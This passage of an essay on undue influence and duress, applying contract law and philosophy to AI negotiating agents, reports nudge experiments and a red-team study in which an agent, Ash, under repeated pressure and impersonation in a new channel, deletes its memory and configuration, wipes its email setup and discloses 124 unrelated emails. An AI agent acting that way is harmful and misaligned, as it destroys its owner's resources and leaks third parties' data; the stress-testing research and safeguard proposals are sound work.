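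If the problem is exploitation, the court would look at the supplier's conduct instead. Exploitation is easier to show when a person planned the pressure, but the supplier's agent might have learned that repetition works without anyone at the company intending it. The impaired-judgment view fits that case better, though it would also let companies deploy weak agents and then get out of deals they regret. A court would probably hold the manufacturer to the deal because it chose its own negotiator.

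The manufacturer's claim would probably fail anyway. Companies negotiating a price do not normally trust each other to look after their interests, and English courts leave commercial parties to protect themselves. The manufacturer would have a better case if its agent had for years ordered whatever the supplier's agent recommended, and the latest recommendation was to pay $30,000 and get nothing in return.

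### How easily pressure moves an agent

Agents can respond strongly to cues much weaker than nagging. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option. They adapted a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of hidden prizes. The player loses points for looking at part of a basket, so a good player looks just enough to choose well.

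*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers ran about 300 to 340 trials per model for each type of nudge. The 14 models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

| Nudge | How often people followed it | How often models followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A basket preselected as the default | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
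| A random basket suggested early | 35% | Much more often for many models |
| A basket suggested late | 25% | Only 7–13% for some models |
| A discount on looking at unhelpful information | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

The default result, though striking, is weak evidence of bad judgment. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, explains that the default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was often sensible. Models that always accepted it scored about as well as people.

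The early suggestions are more worrying. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99% of them, compared with 37% for people in that version, and every model scored worse than people. GPT-4o matched people at about 171 points when there were no suggestions, but it scored below 159 with an early suggestion, while people still scored 172.

Models that reasoned more sometimes resisted nudges about as well as people, but the researchers estimate, according to Dolan, that running such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much. The game also tested only single cues and did not include a counterparty that keeps pushing after the agent says no.

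In February 2026, twenty researchers kept pushing AI agents for two weeks to try to make them fail (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). They gave the agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, without its recommended protection against untrusted users. The researchers wanted to demonstrate which failures were possible, so their cases do not show how common such failures are.

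The clearest case of emotional pressure involved Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. The researcher treated this and each later concession as inadequate. Ash showed him the document, deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, and offered to delete its main memory file, but later withdrew that offer.

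Ash also agreed to leave the chat server, though it had no technical means of doing so. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept answering when people wrote to it. A partly justified complaint had led Ash to make a promise that it could not keep, and that would have made it useless to its owner if it had.

Ash also gave in to repeated requests. Another researcher had told it a secret by email and kept asking it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its own email setup. Its owner could no longer use the agent's email, but the secret remained in the online mailbox.

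In a third case, a researcher blamed Ash for a privacy failure and said time was running out. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine unrelated messages.

False urgency does not always work. In a student thesis at Brown University, Shulman found that warnings that stock was running out had little effect on shopping agents, but signs that a product was popular swayed them.

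Claims of authority worked only in some settings. When a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. There it obeyed him, deleting its memory and configuration files and letting him reassign administrative access. An unusual place is one of the signs of pressure in *Odorizzi*, and a new channel may be the closest equivalent for software. An unusual time matters less, since agents don't get tired.

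The effect of flattery on an agent is less clear. The closest known weakness is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to. Cherep and colleagues suspect this is one reason models follow nudges so readily.

### Can a second reviewer replace independent advice?

Independent advice is the usual way to rebut a presumption of undue influence. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that a solicitor advising a wife should meet her face to face without her husband, explain in plain language what she could lose, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. The bank must give the solicitor the financial facts. If the deal is bad, the solicitor should say so, but normally cannot block it. Even good advice does not prove that the person decided freely, because someone can understand exactly what they are giving away and still act under another person's influence.

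A company could have a second AI model review a deal before its agent commits to it. Like an adviser who meets a wife without her husband in the room, the reviewer should receive no messages from the counterparty. The company also shouldn't simply give the reviewer the whole conversation, since the words that wore down the agent might wear down another copy of the same model. It would be safer to show the reviewer the existing contract, the proposed change and the company's own information about prices and other suppliers.

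But a reviewer can also know too little. Ash obeyed the impostor in the new channel because it could not see what had happened in the old one. The reviewer therefore needs to know that the counterparty asked 50 times, or claimed an authority nobody verified, but does not need to read every appeal.

Requiring the principal's confirmation gives stronger protection than a second model, because the principal can refuse. After Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave, its owner told it that the server was Ash's and that Ash could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied that it would stay. The owner could have prevented most of the damage if Ash had consulted him before its first large concession.

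Human reviewers can miss problems too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh) studies changes in presentation that influence AI agents but make little difference to humans, so a manager might read the message that swayed an agent and see nothing wrong with it. The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* complained that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade, and a manager approving hundreds of deals a day might be no more careful.

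Asking for confirmation only when it matters would help, and the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) suggests a way to do that. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner jointly borrowed £384,000 against their home. The bank knew that £39,500 of this would pay off his own debts, but treated the loan as joint borrowing and took none of the steps that *Etridge* requires. The lower courts accepted this because most of the loan appeared to be for the couple's shared purposes. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that in a non-commercial loan, a bank must take the protective steps whenever more than a trivial part of the money visibly goes to pay one borrower's debts. The bank does not have to estimate how likely undue influence is.

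A buying agent could follow a similar rule and ask its principal before accepting a new liability above a small amount if the principal would get nothing new in return. Paying $30,000 extra for parts the supplier already owes would require approval, but paying more for faster delivery would not. The agent could apply this rule without recognising that it was being manipulated, and recognising manipulation is the judgment that pressure is most likely to impair.

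The manager's approval would also make the promise harder to escape. Banks ask for a solicitor's confirmation so that the wife cannot dispute the debt afterwards. Similarly, a manager who approved the $30,000 after reading a fair account of the negotiation would struggle to claim undue influence. A supplier that wants to be sure of being paid therefore has its own reason to ask for approval.

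## Why does the law refuse to enforce coerced agreements, and can enforcement help the victim?

Courts protect victims of coercion by letting them cancel promises they made under threat. But a supplier that threatens to withhold parts may refuse the buyer's promise if it expects the buyer to cancel, and may withhold the parts instead. So the protection can hurt the victim, depending on what the threatener would have done if no promise had been on offer.

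### Why let the victim cancel?

The oldest explanation for not enforcing coerced agreements is that the victim did not really consent. Courts enforce voluntary agreements, and *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* (Kostritsky, 1989) describes duress as the defence that reflects this principle. But most victims of threats do choose. Justice Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1918 that it is always in the interest of a person under duress to choose the lesser of two evils, and that such a choice is typical of duress. The law professor John Dalzell went further in 1942, arguing that the worse the alternative, the more genuinely the victim consents to the agreement that avoids it.

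Lack of consent also doesn't explain why the law treats a robber differently from a surgeon. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative to paying for it, yet the agreement to pay is binding. The difference is that the robber created the danger and the surgeon didn't. One could say that consent only counts if nobody has wrongfully narrowed the person's choices, but then the law's refusal rests mainly on the threatener's wrong, and much less on the state of the victim's will.

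The rule about innocent banks supports the same conclusion. The bank can enforce the manufacturer's guarantee of the hacker's loan because it didn't know about the threat, but the manufacturer would have been just as unwilling if the bank had known. This suggests that the lack of consent isn't what makes such a guarantee defective.

The bank's innocence does matter if the aim is to stop wrongdoers from profiting. A federal trial judge in Houston relied on this reasoning in *United States v. McBride* (1983). In 1982 a group planted bombs at a Gulf Oil plant in Texas and demanded $15 million. After FBI agents arrested John McBride and Jill Bird in Colorado, McBride offered to tell the government everything if it let Bird go. A prosecutor there, who believed more bombs were about to explode, agreed in writing not to prosecute her. Investigators had already found all five bombs.

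McBride kept his side of the deal, and he had not threatened the prosecutor. The judge still found duress, because only the threats in the group's letter to Gulf made McBride's information worth a promise. The judge wrote that enforcing the deal would let McBride and Bird profit from their earlier crimes. The Colorado prosecutor had affirmed the agreement by asking a court to dismiss the charges, but the judge refused to let the agreement block Bird's prosecution in Texas.

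This principle is more convincing than the appeal to consent, but it needs a separate account of which threats are wrong, and Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows could not agree on one in *Times Travel*. It also fits badly with the rule on affirmation. The shipyard in *North Ocean Shipping* kept its extra 10% because the buyers waited eight months to complain, though the delay did not make the yard's gain any less wrongful.

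The third justification is deterrence. If the supplier knows that it can never collect the $30,000, it has little reason to extract the promise, so refusing enforcement protects every buyer it might have threatened. Courts must also order refunds, as the New York court did for Loral, or threateners will demand cash instead. A refund order is of little use against an anonymous hacker. Some people will also extract promises even when the law won't enforce them. The philosopher Chwang points out that a mugger may lose almost nothing by demanding a promise, and that the victim may not know or believe that coerced promises do not bind.

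A more serious limit is that deterrence works only on a threatener that wants the reward and would otherwise leave the victim alone. Some threateners would do the harmful thing even with no reward to gain.

### The kidnapper who wants to let go

The economist Thomas Schelling described such a case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but he fears the prisoner will identify him to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet. Both want the kidnapper to believe the promise, but the kidnapper can't, because nothing will stop the prisoner from talking once he is free.

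Schelling suggested a grim way for a prisoner to assure his kidnapper that he will stay silent if released. The prisoner can confess something shameful he has done or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. This gives the kidnapper a secret to blackmail him with, so the kidnapper can expect his silence and let him live.

A court that enforced promises of silence would help this prisoner, which shows that being able to escape a promise can hurt the person who made it. But enforcement would also make kidnapping safer for kidnappers and deprive the public of witnesses, so hardly anyone would want such a rule.

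### A real threat and a bluff

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, apply the same reasoning to contracts. They argue that when a seller threatens to break a contract unless the buyer pays more, courts should enforce the new price if the threat was credible, however coercive it was. A threat is credible if the seller would really have carried it out after a refusal. In their model, this means that

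C − p > D

where C is the seller's cost of performing, p is the contract price, and D is what the seller expects to pay in damages if it breaks the contract. The left side is the seller's loss from delivering as agreed.

In the parts case, suppose that supplying the parts costs the supplier $90,000 and that the contract caps its liability for non-delivery at $5,000. Withholding the parts would lose it the $10,000 profit on the $100,000 contract plus $5,000 in liability, or $15,000 in all. Its threat is therefore a bluff, because if the buyer refuses to pay more, the supplier will do better by delivering.

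Now suppose that the price of steel has jumped and the parts cost $120,000 to supply. Delivering at the contract price would lose the supplier $20,000, while withholding would cost it only the $5,000 in damages, so its threat to withhold is credible. The formula leaves out the buyer's $200,000 loss, which explains why the buyer would pay but gives the supplier no reason to withhold.

If the threat is real and the buyer can make a binding promise, the buyer pays $30,000 extra and gets its parts, and the supplier makes $10,000. If the buyer can't make a binding promise, the supplier expects to end up with only $100,000, so it withholds the parts. The buyer then loses $195,000, which is the cost of the stoppage minus the capped damages. The right to cancel was supposed to protect the buyer, but it leaves the buyer $165,000 worse off.

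If the threat is a bluff, enforcement hurts the victim instead. A supplier that can't collect on a promise gains nothing by extracting one, so it delivers at the agreed price. If courts would enforce the promise, a buyer that can't see the supplier's costs might pay $30,000 for a delivery the supplier would have made anyway.

The table shows what the buyer loses under three possible rules. The last column assumes that the threat has a 50% chance of being real and that the buyer cannot tell whether it is.

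| Rule | Real threat | Bluff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts never enforce the promise | $195,000 | $0 | $97,500 |
| Courts always enforce it | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Courts enforce it only if the threat was real | $30,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

Under the second rule, a buyer would pay whenever it thought the chance that the threat was real was above about 15%, since 15% of $195,000 is roughly $30,000. Bluffing would be very profitable. The third rule is best for the buyer, who can promise now and let a court examine the supplier's costs later. A bluffing supplier would expect to fail that examination, so it would not make the threat.

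Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar claim that duress law in practice works like the first rule. Courts cancel a promise if the victim had no reasonable alternative, and a victim with a good alternative would not have given in. Courts would therefore cancel nearly every coerced price increase that reaches them.

One of their examples closely resembles the parts case. In *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), Galtaco had agreed to supply brake parts for three years. Two years in, it was losing money and said it would shut down unless Kelsey-Hayes paid 30% more. Kelsey-Hayes agreed, and a month later agreed to another 30%. Kelsey-Hayes then refused to pay anything above the original price. A federal court in Michigan sided with Kelsey-Hayes on duress, because a delay in brake parts could have halted car production.

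The court did not ask whether Galtaco was bluffing, and Galtaco almost certainly wasn't. Before the price rise, its board had already decided to close the business, which did close when the contract ended. If Galtaco had known it would not get the higher price, it would probably have closed earlier and left Kelsey-Hayes without parts.

Courts do sometimes enforce such price rises, though. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), Rhode Island's highest court enforced a higher payment to a contractor whose costs had risen unexpectedly and substantially. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a market shift that makes a contract unprofitable can also be a good-faith reason to ask for more. But some courts refuse to enforce a price rise that a seller extracted by threatening to stop deliveries, even if the seller's losses were real.

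A court could also enforce part of a promise. The supplier with the $120,000 costs needs only $15,000 more to make delivering as attractive as withholding, so a court could reduce the $30,000 to a little over $15,000. This would also address the worry about wrongful profit, since at $115,000 the supplier still loses $5,000 on the contract. But judges may recognize that the old price was too low without knowing what the right one is.

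If the buyer hears about steel prices before it is threatened, it could also offer to pay whatever extra amount makes delivery worthwhile. After that, a threat to withhold the parts unless it pays $30,000 is no longer credible. This only works if courts will enforce the offer.

Courts' mistakes matter less than one might expect if their only mistake is failing to recognise real cost increases. Suppose they do this 20% of the time. The supplier will demand a price rise 25% larger to make up for the risk, so the smallest rise it will accept goes from $15,000 to $18,750. The buyer will accept a larger rise because it might not have to pay, so the parties still make a deal. But if courts also sometimes believe a supplier that is lying about its costs, bluffing becomes profitable again, and some buyers will refuse even demands based on real cost increases.

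The strongest reply is that the supplier's threat was only credible because its liability was so low. If the supplier had to pay the full $200,000 and could afford to, it would deliver at a $20,000 loss. A fixed price is meant to put the risk of rising steel prices on the supplier, and enforcing the price rise moves that risk back to the buyer. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept this but answer that refusing enforcement doesn't fix the problem, because the buyer then bears an uncompensated breach. They are right about a buyer already stuck with a weak contract, but a buyer still drafting one would do better to remove the liability cap and check that the supplier can pay.

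### Threats made credible on purpose

A supplier can also make its own threat credible, for example by running up its costs or borrowing so heavily that it could never pay damages. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar admit that this weakens their case, and suggest that courts refuse to enforce a price rise if they can see that the supplier did this deliberately. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, make this the main test. They would let the victim cancel the agreement if the threatener invested in its threat only to transfer existing wealth to itself.

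Software could make this kind of manipulation easy. A developer could train the supplier's agent to carry out every threat it makes and show the buyer proof. The threat to withhold would then be credible even if the supplier's costs were $90,000 and carrying it out would lose the supplier $15,000. If courts asked only whether the supplier would have followed through, they would have to enforce the buyer's promise, and every supplier would have a reason to build such an agent.

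Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, asks a better question for this case: would the threatened action have happened if no threat had been possible? The supplier facing costs of $120,000 would have withheld the parts even if it couldn't contact the buyer, so its message is a warning, and a binding promise can only help both parties. The supplier with the stubborn agent would have delivered the parts. Its threat is credible only because it can be used to extract money, so Elhauge would call it contrived and coercive.

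The same question resolves the leak variant. Without any prospect of payment, the supplier would have had little reason to steal the manufacturer's data. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar extend their argument from contracts to coercion in general in *Credible Coercion* (2004), and they likewise accept that cancelling a promise can help victims if it deters people from making threats. But this deterrence doesn't help a manufacturer whose data the supplier already has, and that manufacturer may have to suffer the leak so that others are safer.

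### Ransom bills

For centuries, courts did enforce one type of promise made to an armed captor. During wars in the 18th and 19th centuries, governments licensed private warships, called privateers, to seize enemy merchant ships. A privateer normally had to bring its prize to a port where a court could confirm the capture and sell the ship. The voyage was risky, and in the War of 1812, fewer than a third of the American crews who tried to sail captured ships home reached port.

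Leeson and Nowrasteh, in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, describe how a captured ship's master could instead sign a ransom bill, which bound the ship's owners to pay an agreed sum, and then sail on. In October 1711 the British privateer *Ambuscade* captured a French ship carrying fish, salt and oil. Its master, Jacques Ayreau, promised about £950 and got seventy days to finish his voyage. The bill protected him from other British privateers, since a British court would not award them a ship that had already been ransomed.

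Both captor and owner could gain from ransoming a captured ship. Nathaniel Fanning, who commanded a French privateer, ransomed some British ships for about half their value rather than risk sending them to France. Owners sometimes planned for ransom. John Reynell told the captain of the *Bolton* to offer up to £1,200 if captured, and more if the ship was loaded with sugar. Gerard Beekman set a limit of £50 for an old ship full of lumber.

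The captor had to release the ship before being paid, so it usually kept one or two officers as hostages to secure payment. Ayreau left two men with the *Ambuscade*, and the bill set a daily allowance for their food.

Courts gave the hostages a way to make the owners pay. An enemy privateer generally could not sue in Britain, but a captive British master could. In 1696 John Munden, master of the *Reyner*, promised £170 to a French privateer and went to prison in St Malo as security. The owners never paid. From prison, Munden brought a claim against the ship and won, so the privateer was paid and Munden was freed. A captor could also wait for the ship to visit a foreign port and have it seized there for the debt.

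Judges could enforce these ransom bills without rewarding a wrong, because the law of war allowed privateers to capture enemy merchant ships. The threat was also real, because the captor already had the ship and was entitled to keep it. A master who could not make a binding promise would have lost the ship. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect enforcement to help the victim in this situation, and it did. Privateers captured 3,386 British merchant ships between 1776 and 1783 and released 507 of them for ransom, slightly more than the 495 that the Royal Navy recaptured.

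Britain nevertheless banned its merchant ships from paying ransoms in 1782 and its privateers from accepting them in 1793. France also ended the practice in 1782. The usual explanation for the British ban on paying is that ransoms helped the enemy's war effort. The navy had no chance to recapture a ransomed ship, and a privateer that did not have to escort its prizes home could stay at sea and attack more ships. Leeson and Nowrasteh, who admire the system, concede that it also encouraged plunder by making it cheaper. They could not tell whether the extra attacks outweighed the savings.

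A shipowner whose vessel had just been captured had good reason to want an enforceable ransom bill, while owners of ships still at sea had reason to want such bills banned. The ban did not fully work. British masters were still signing ransom bills thirty years later, during the War of 1812, and American privateers accepted them because they could seize the ship in a foreign port if the ransom went unpaid. Whalers that never visited such ports could not offer this security.

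### Promises to hostage-takers

Courts have been much less willing to enforce promises to criminals. The best-known American case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Frank Gorham, Jr* (1975). On 11 October 1972, prisoners at the District of Columbia jail used a smuggled pistol to take eleven officers hostage. When Kenneth Hardy, the city's director of corrections, went into the cellblock, they took him hostage too. Over about twelve hours, they beat him with a hammer and a metal chair leg and put a noose around his neck. He signed a note promising "no reprisals of any kind" and saying he would not bring court action against them.

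The government prosecuted them anyway. Two of the prisoners argued on appeal that Hardy's note should have protected them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, mainly because Hardy had not promised immunity from prosecution and had no power to grant it. Hardy had testified that he meant only that staff would not beat the prisoners or lock them down permanently. The judges added that even a promise of immunity would have been voidable for duress and contrary to public policy.

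*Gorham* therefore supports the duress rule less strongly than its facts suggest, since the prisoners would have lost even if Hardy had signed without being threatened. But the extra reasons show why judges treat these promises differently from a price rise. A promise not to prosecute gives away something that belongs to the public, and if courts enforced such promises, a hostage-taker could commit a serious crime and bargain his way out of punishment.

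Refusing to enforce these agreements puts future hostages at risk. A prisoner who knows about *Gorham* has no reason to accept a written promise, and may demand a getaway car or hold the hostages longer. Officials who promise immunity in an emergency rely on the hostage-taker not knowing the law. In *McBride*, a Texas prosecutor who approved the deal had told a colleague that no court would enforce it because it was made under duress. The deal still got McBride to talk, but it would not have if he had known what the prosecutor said.

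### Treaties signed under force

International law faces the same problem. For most of history, a treaty was valid even if one side had signed it under threat of force. Wars usually ended with the loser accepting terms to avoid something worse, and lawyers feared that no peace would last if the loser could later plead coercion.

That position became hard to defend once states outlawed aggressive war. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void, not merely voidable, if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. The victim therefore cannot make the treaty valid by waiting too long to object. The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, wanted a state that had escaped the threat to decide again, as an equal, whether to accept such a treaty.

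The article does not mention economic pressure. A group of mostly developing countries proposed including it, but Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. The UK Supreme Court later made a similar distinction between force and trade pressure in Ukraine's case.

Article 52 covers only unlawful force, so peace settlements can remain valid. A country that fights off an invader may hold the invader to the terms the invader accepted in defeat. Article 75 adds that nothing in the Convention affects treaty obligations that an aggressor incurs because of lawful measures against its aggression. Without these limits, a defeated aggressor could sign a treaty to end the war, rebuild its army, and then declare the treaty void.

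Refusing enforcement is hardest to justify when a country is losing to an aggressor. The country might prefer to give up a province to save the rest, but a treaty doing so would be void under Article 52. Knowing this, the aggressor may keep fighting or insist on leaving its troops in the province. The rule can leave the present victim worse off in order to make conquest less rewarding. Parliament made the same tradeoff when it banned ransom bills.

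Approval by an outside body can sometimes avoid the problem. In 1999, without the UN Security Council's authorisation, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until it agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. Yugoslavia might later have argued that Article 52 made the agreement void. But the day after it was signed, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244, which required the withdrawal on the Council's own authority. Similarly, a commercial contract could let an arbitrator check the supplier's costs and order a price rise if they had really increased. The supplier would then not have to rely on a promise made under threat, and would gain nothing by bluffing.

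## Is anyone morally bound by a promise made to a threatener?

People often think they should keep promises that no court would enforce. If you promise to help a friend move house, the lack of a contract doesn't excuse you. So the manufacturer might have a perfect defence of duress and still morally owe the supplier $30,000.

### Pirates, thieves and highwaymen

The Roman statesman Cicero argued in 44 BC that someone who promises pirates a ransom and then doesn't pay does nothing wrong, even if he swore an oath. He reasoned that a pirate is everyone's enemy, and nobody can share obligations with such a person. But he thought an oath to a lawful enemy in a declared war was binding. He praised Regulus, a Roman general whom Carthage had captured and sent to Rome to arrange an exchange of prisoners, for keeping his oath to return if the exchange failed. Regulus advised the Senate against the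 exchange, then went back to Carthage and died there.

This distinction fits the ransom bills that courts enforced for privateers. But it depends only on who the threatener is, even though Regulus was as much in his captors' power as any pirate's prisoner. It also gives little guidance on a supplier that trades lawfully for years but makes one illegitimate threat.

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that promises made from fear are binding. He reasoned that a choice made from fear is still voluntary, and that a promise to pay for one's life is an exchange of money for life. A prisoner of war whose captor trusts him to pay his ransom must therefore pay it, and a weak prince must keep a bad peace with a strong one unless some new cause for fear arises. The fear that led him to promise can't excuse him, since it didn't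 stop him from promising. Hobbes also warned that if such promises weren't binding, captors would kill their prisoners, and many governments would lose their authority because people had first submitted to them out of fear.

The exchange argument works best where Hobbes first applied it, in a world without government. He thought that nobody there has a right not to be killed, so a captor who proposes to spare a prisoner is offering to give something up. Once people do have a right to their lives, a robber who spares a victim in return for a promise gives the victim only what they were already entitled to. Hobbes also thought that someone who promises a thief money must pay it only "till the Civill Law discharge me", and the law of duress now does so in most countries.

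David Hume agreed that fear is a motive like any other. In *Of the obligation of promises*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he therefore argued that promising money to a surgeon differs from promising it to a robber because of the purpose of promises, not the act of choosing. People invented promises because they were useful. For example, two farmers whose corn ripens on different days can help each other only if the one helped first can be trusted to return the favour. In his view, promises to robbers don't bind because treating them as binding wouldn't serve the public.

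Hume's argument makes the answer depend on facts that could change. If bandits killed everyone who couldn't make a binding promise, and rarely took prisoners just to extract promises, the argument might favour keeping promises to bandits.

Adam Smith separated what a judge should enforce from what a good person should do. In *Of the Manner in Which Different Authors Have Treated of the Practical Rules of Morality*, the last section of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he considered a traveller who promises a highwayman money to save his life. Smith thought it would be absurd for a judge to make the traveller pay, but that the traveller might still pay out of respect for his own honesty. He thought most people would blame a gentleman a little for promising five pounds and not paying, but would think him ridiculous if he handed over a hundred thousand pounds, or ruined his family, to keep his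 word to a thief. Smith could find no rule for the cases in between. He thought the promise deserved more respect if it was solemn, or if the highwayman had been gallant.

On this view, the traveller can have a reason to pay even though the highwayman has no right to the money. The idea is stronger than Adam Smith's evidence for it. Smith relied on the shame that people attach to a broken promise, whatever the excuse, and compared it to the dishonour that people of his time attached to women who had been raped, though he knew those women were innocent. If people can attach shame to someone who did nothing wrong, the traveller's shame doesn't show that he ought to have paid.

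A century later, Sidgwick tried in *Methods of Ethics* to state ordinary morality precisely and found it still unclear on this point. He mostly discussed fraud. A promise that someone would never have made without being lied to probably doesn't bind, but the answer is less clear if the lie was only one reason among several, or if the other side merely kept quiet about something. Sidgwick saw similar difficulties in promises that people make partly because of some degree of illegal violence or intimidation. Barton made this kind of promise when he signed Armstrong's deed partly from fear of murder and partly for business reasons.

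### The case that coerced promises never bind

Most philosophers now think that coerced promises usually don't bind. Chwang goes further in *On Coerced Promises*, arguing that a promise made because of a threat never adds any moral reason to do what was promised. His main example is a mugger whose victim has no cash. The mugger makes her promise to post him some money tomorrow, and then leaves the country for good. The example requires him to leave because, if he could come back and hurt her, this would be an ordinary robbery spread over two days, and the promise would add nothing to the case.

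Chwang argues that promises exist to let people take on obligations by their own choice, without waiting for anyone else to impose them. A mugger who extracts a promise is imposing an obligation, so recognising it would not serve that purpose. Chwang compares the promise to coerced consent to surgery, which has no moral force at all, rather than some force that the wrong of coercion outweighs.

Schelling's kidnapped prisoner is a problem for this argument, because a rule that cancels his promise of silence gives him less control over what happens to him. Chwang answers a similar objection by saying that if some coerced promises were binding, threateners would raise the stakes until theirs were binding too. That is a good reason for a strict rule, but it concerns incentives, which brings Chwang closer to Hume than his main argument suggests.

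*Coercion and Lies* (Hawley 2017) summarises a different reply from David Owens. He holds that a promise binds the speaker only if being able to bind herself serves her interest in controlling what she owes to others. Staying alive is a different interest, so the prisoner's promise could fail this test even though he badly needs his kidnapper to believe it. Japa Pallikkathayil similarly argues that coercion impairs a person's authority to change their own obligations. The victim still chooses what to say, but the choice no longer has its usual moral effect.

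There are four well-known cases in which a coerced promise seems to bind:

- A defeated army promises to stop fighting. John Deigh argues that such promises can bind.
- A father with a shotgun makes a young man promise to marry the daughter he got pregnant.
- Parents make a child promise to behave.
- A judge makes an offender promise to reform.

The last two come from Owens, who thinks coercion cancels a promise only if the coercion wrongs the person who promises. A parent who threatens a fair punishment doesn't wrong the child.

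Chwang first replies that in real life these threats continue. The winning army keeps its weapons and the judge can still send the offender to prison, so people comply because they fear what will happen later. He then considers cases with no later threat and asks whether the threatener had a right to do what it threatened. Nazi Germany had no right to annihilate France, so French citizens could join the resistance without worrying about the terms of surrender. But if a country is fighting an aggressor and may rightly continue, its proposal to stop is an offer, and the aggressor's promise is binding because nobody coerced the aggressor.

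He treats families in the same way. If a mother may give her son ten minutes of quiet time for stepping on another child's sandcastle, she makes him an offer when she lets him promise to apologise instead. If she threatens to shoot him, his promise has no force. The boy should still apologise for stepping on the sandcastle, but if he doesn't, his only wrong is failing to apologise, because the promise didn't bind him.

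This comes close to making the thesis true by definition, since any coerced promise that seems to bind counts as a response to an offer instead. Chwang and Owens would agree about most cases but disagree about whether to call them coercion. On either view, the manufacturer's promise binds it in the non-renewal variant, where the supplier may refuse to renew, but not in the original parts case or the leak variant.

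Surrender to an unjust army remains a hard case. Chwang accepts that waving a white flag at such an army creates no obligation. But the army's soldiers stop shooting when they see the flag, and they would be foolish to stop if the side surrendering felt free to resume fighting. Deigh stresses that enemies need some way to make commitments to each other, and the losing side needs it most.

### Which penalties spoil a promise?

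If the answer depends entirely on whether the threatener wronged the victim, it helps to know which wrongs matter. Dougherty (2019) answers this in detail for consent in *Why does duress undermine consent?*. His account needs some adapting for promises, which create duties rather than release people from them.

Dougherty compares two demands on the owner of a struggling nightclub. In the first, a customer wants to be let into the VIP area and will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. In the second, the customer will otherwise spread false rumours that would also cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times. The pressure and the owner's state of mind are the same in both cases, but only the first consent is valid, so the difference must lie in the penalty.

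Under his Complaint Principle, consent is normally invalid if three things are true:

1. The person consents only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing.
2. The person has a legitimate complaint against someone attaching that penalty.
3. The complaint is about how the penalty changes their incentives.

The third condition excludes wrongs that don't affect whether consent is valid. If the customer is the owner's spouse, and the threat to stay away is humiliating, the owner can complain about the humiliation but has still given valid consent.

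The principle sets no minimum for how bad the threatened penalty must be, so a threat to smash someone's glasses is enough to invalidate their consent to a pinch. This is stricter on threateners than either the law or Kiener's view. In law, it usually matters whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, and Kiener thinks a threat can be too slight to invalidate consent. The principle also doesn't require that anyone be manipulating the victim. Suppose a man knows he will lose control and smash your glasses unless you let him pinch you, and he warns you out of concern. Dougherty thinks your consent is invalid here too.

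He makes one exception, for sincere requests to someone who can't stop the threat. If a bully is going to smash your vase unless a bystander smashes your teapot, you can validly ask the bystander to smash the teapot. Promises seem to need the same exception. If you borrow money from a passer-by to pay off a mugger and promise to repay it, you should repay it.

### Could the victim still owe something?

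Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that coerced agreements do create obligations, though perhaps not moral ones. She sees an agreement as a joint decision. If Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five, they have committed themselves together, and neither can end the commitment without the other. This is true even of a pointless agreement, such as one friend agreeing to say "Bip" and the other "Bop". But other reasons can outweigh the obligation. Someone who has agreed to attend a party may skip it to save a life.

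This account doesn't require the parties to be free from threats. If a trickster gets a woman to sign a contract by pretending to want her autograph, she hasn't decided to agree to anything, but if he points a gun at her, she may well decide to sign. Gilbert therefore thinks that the young man facing the shotgun has agreed to marry. He may owe the father nothing morally, and the father can't complain if the young man backs out. But if the young man later likes the idea of the marriage and can't make up his mind, the agreement gives him a reason to go ahead. A woman who agrees to sit still while an intruder ransacks her house also has an obligation to do so, but she may have a moral duty to escape.

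It is odd to say that this woman remains under an obligation until the intruder agrees to release her. Gilbert can accept this because the obligation so rarely determines what the woman should do. That also narrows Gilbert's dispute with Chwang, who credits Gilbert with showing that coerced promises are possible. They disagree about whether any reason to keep such a promise remains, and that reason would matter only when little else is at stake, as with Adam Smith's five pounds.

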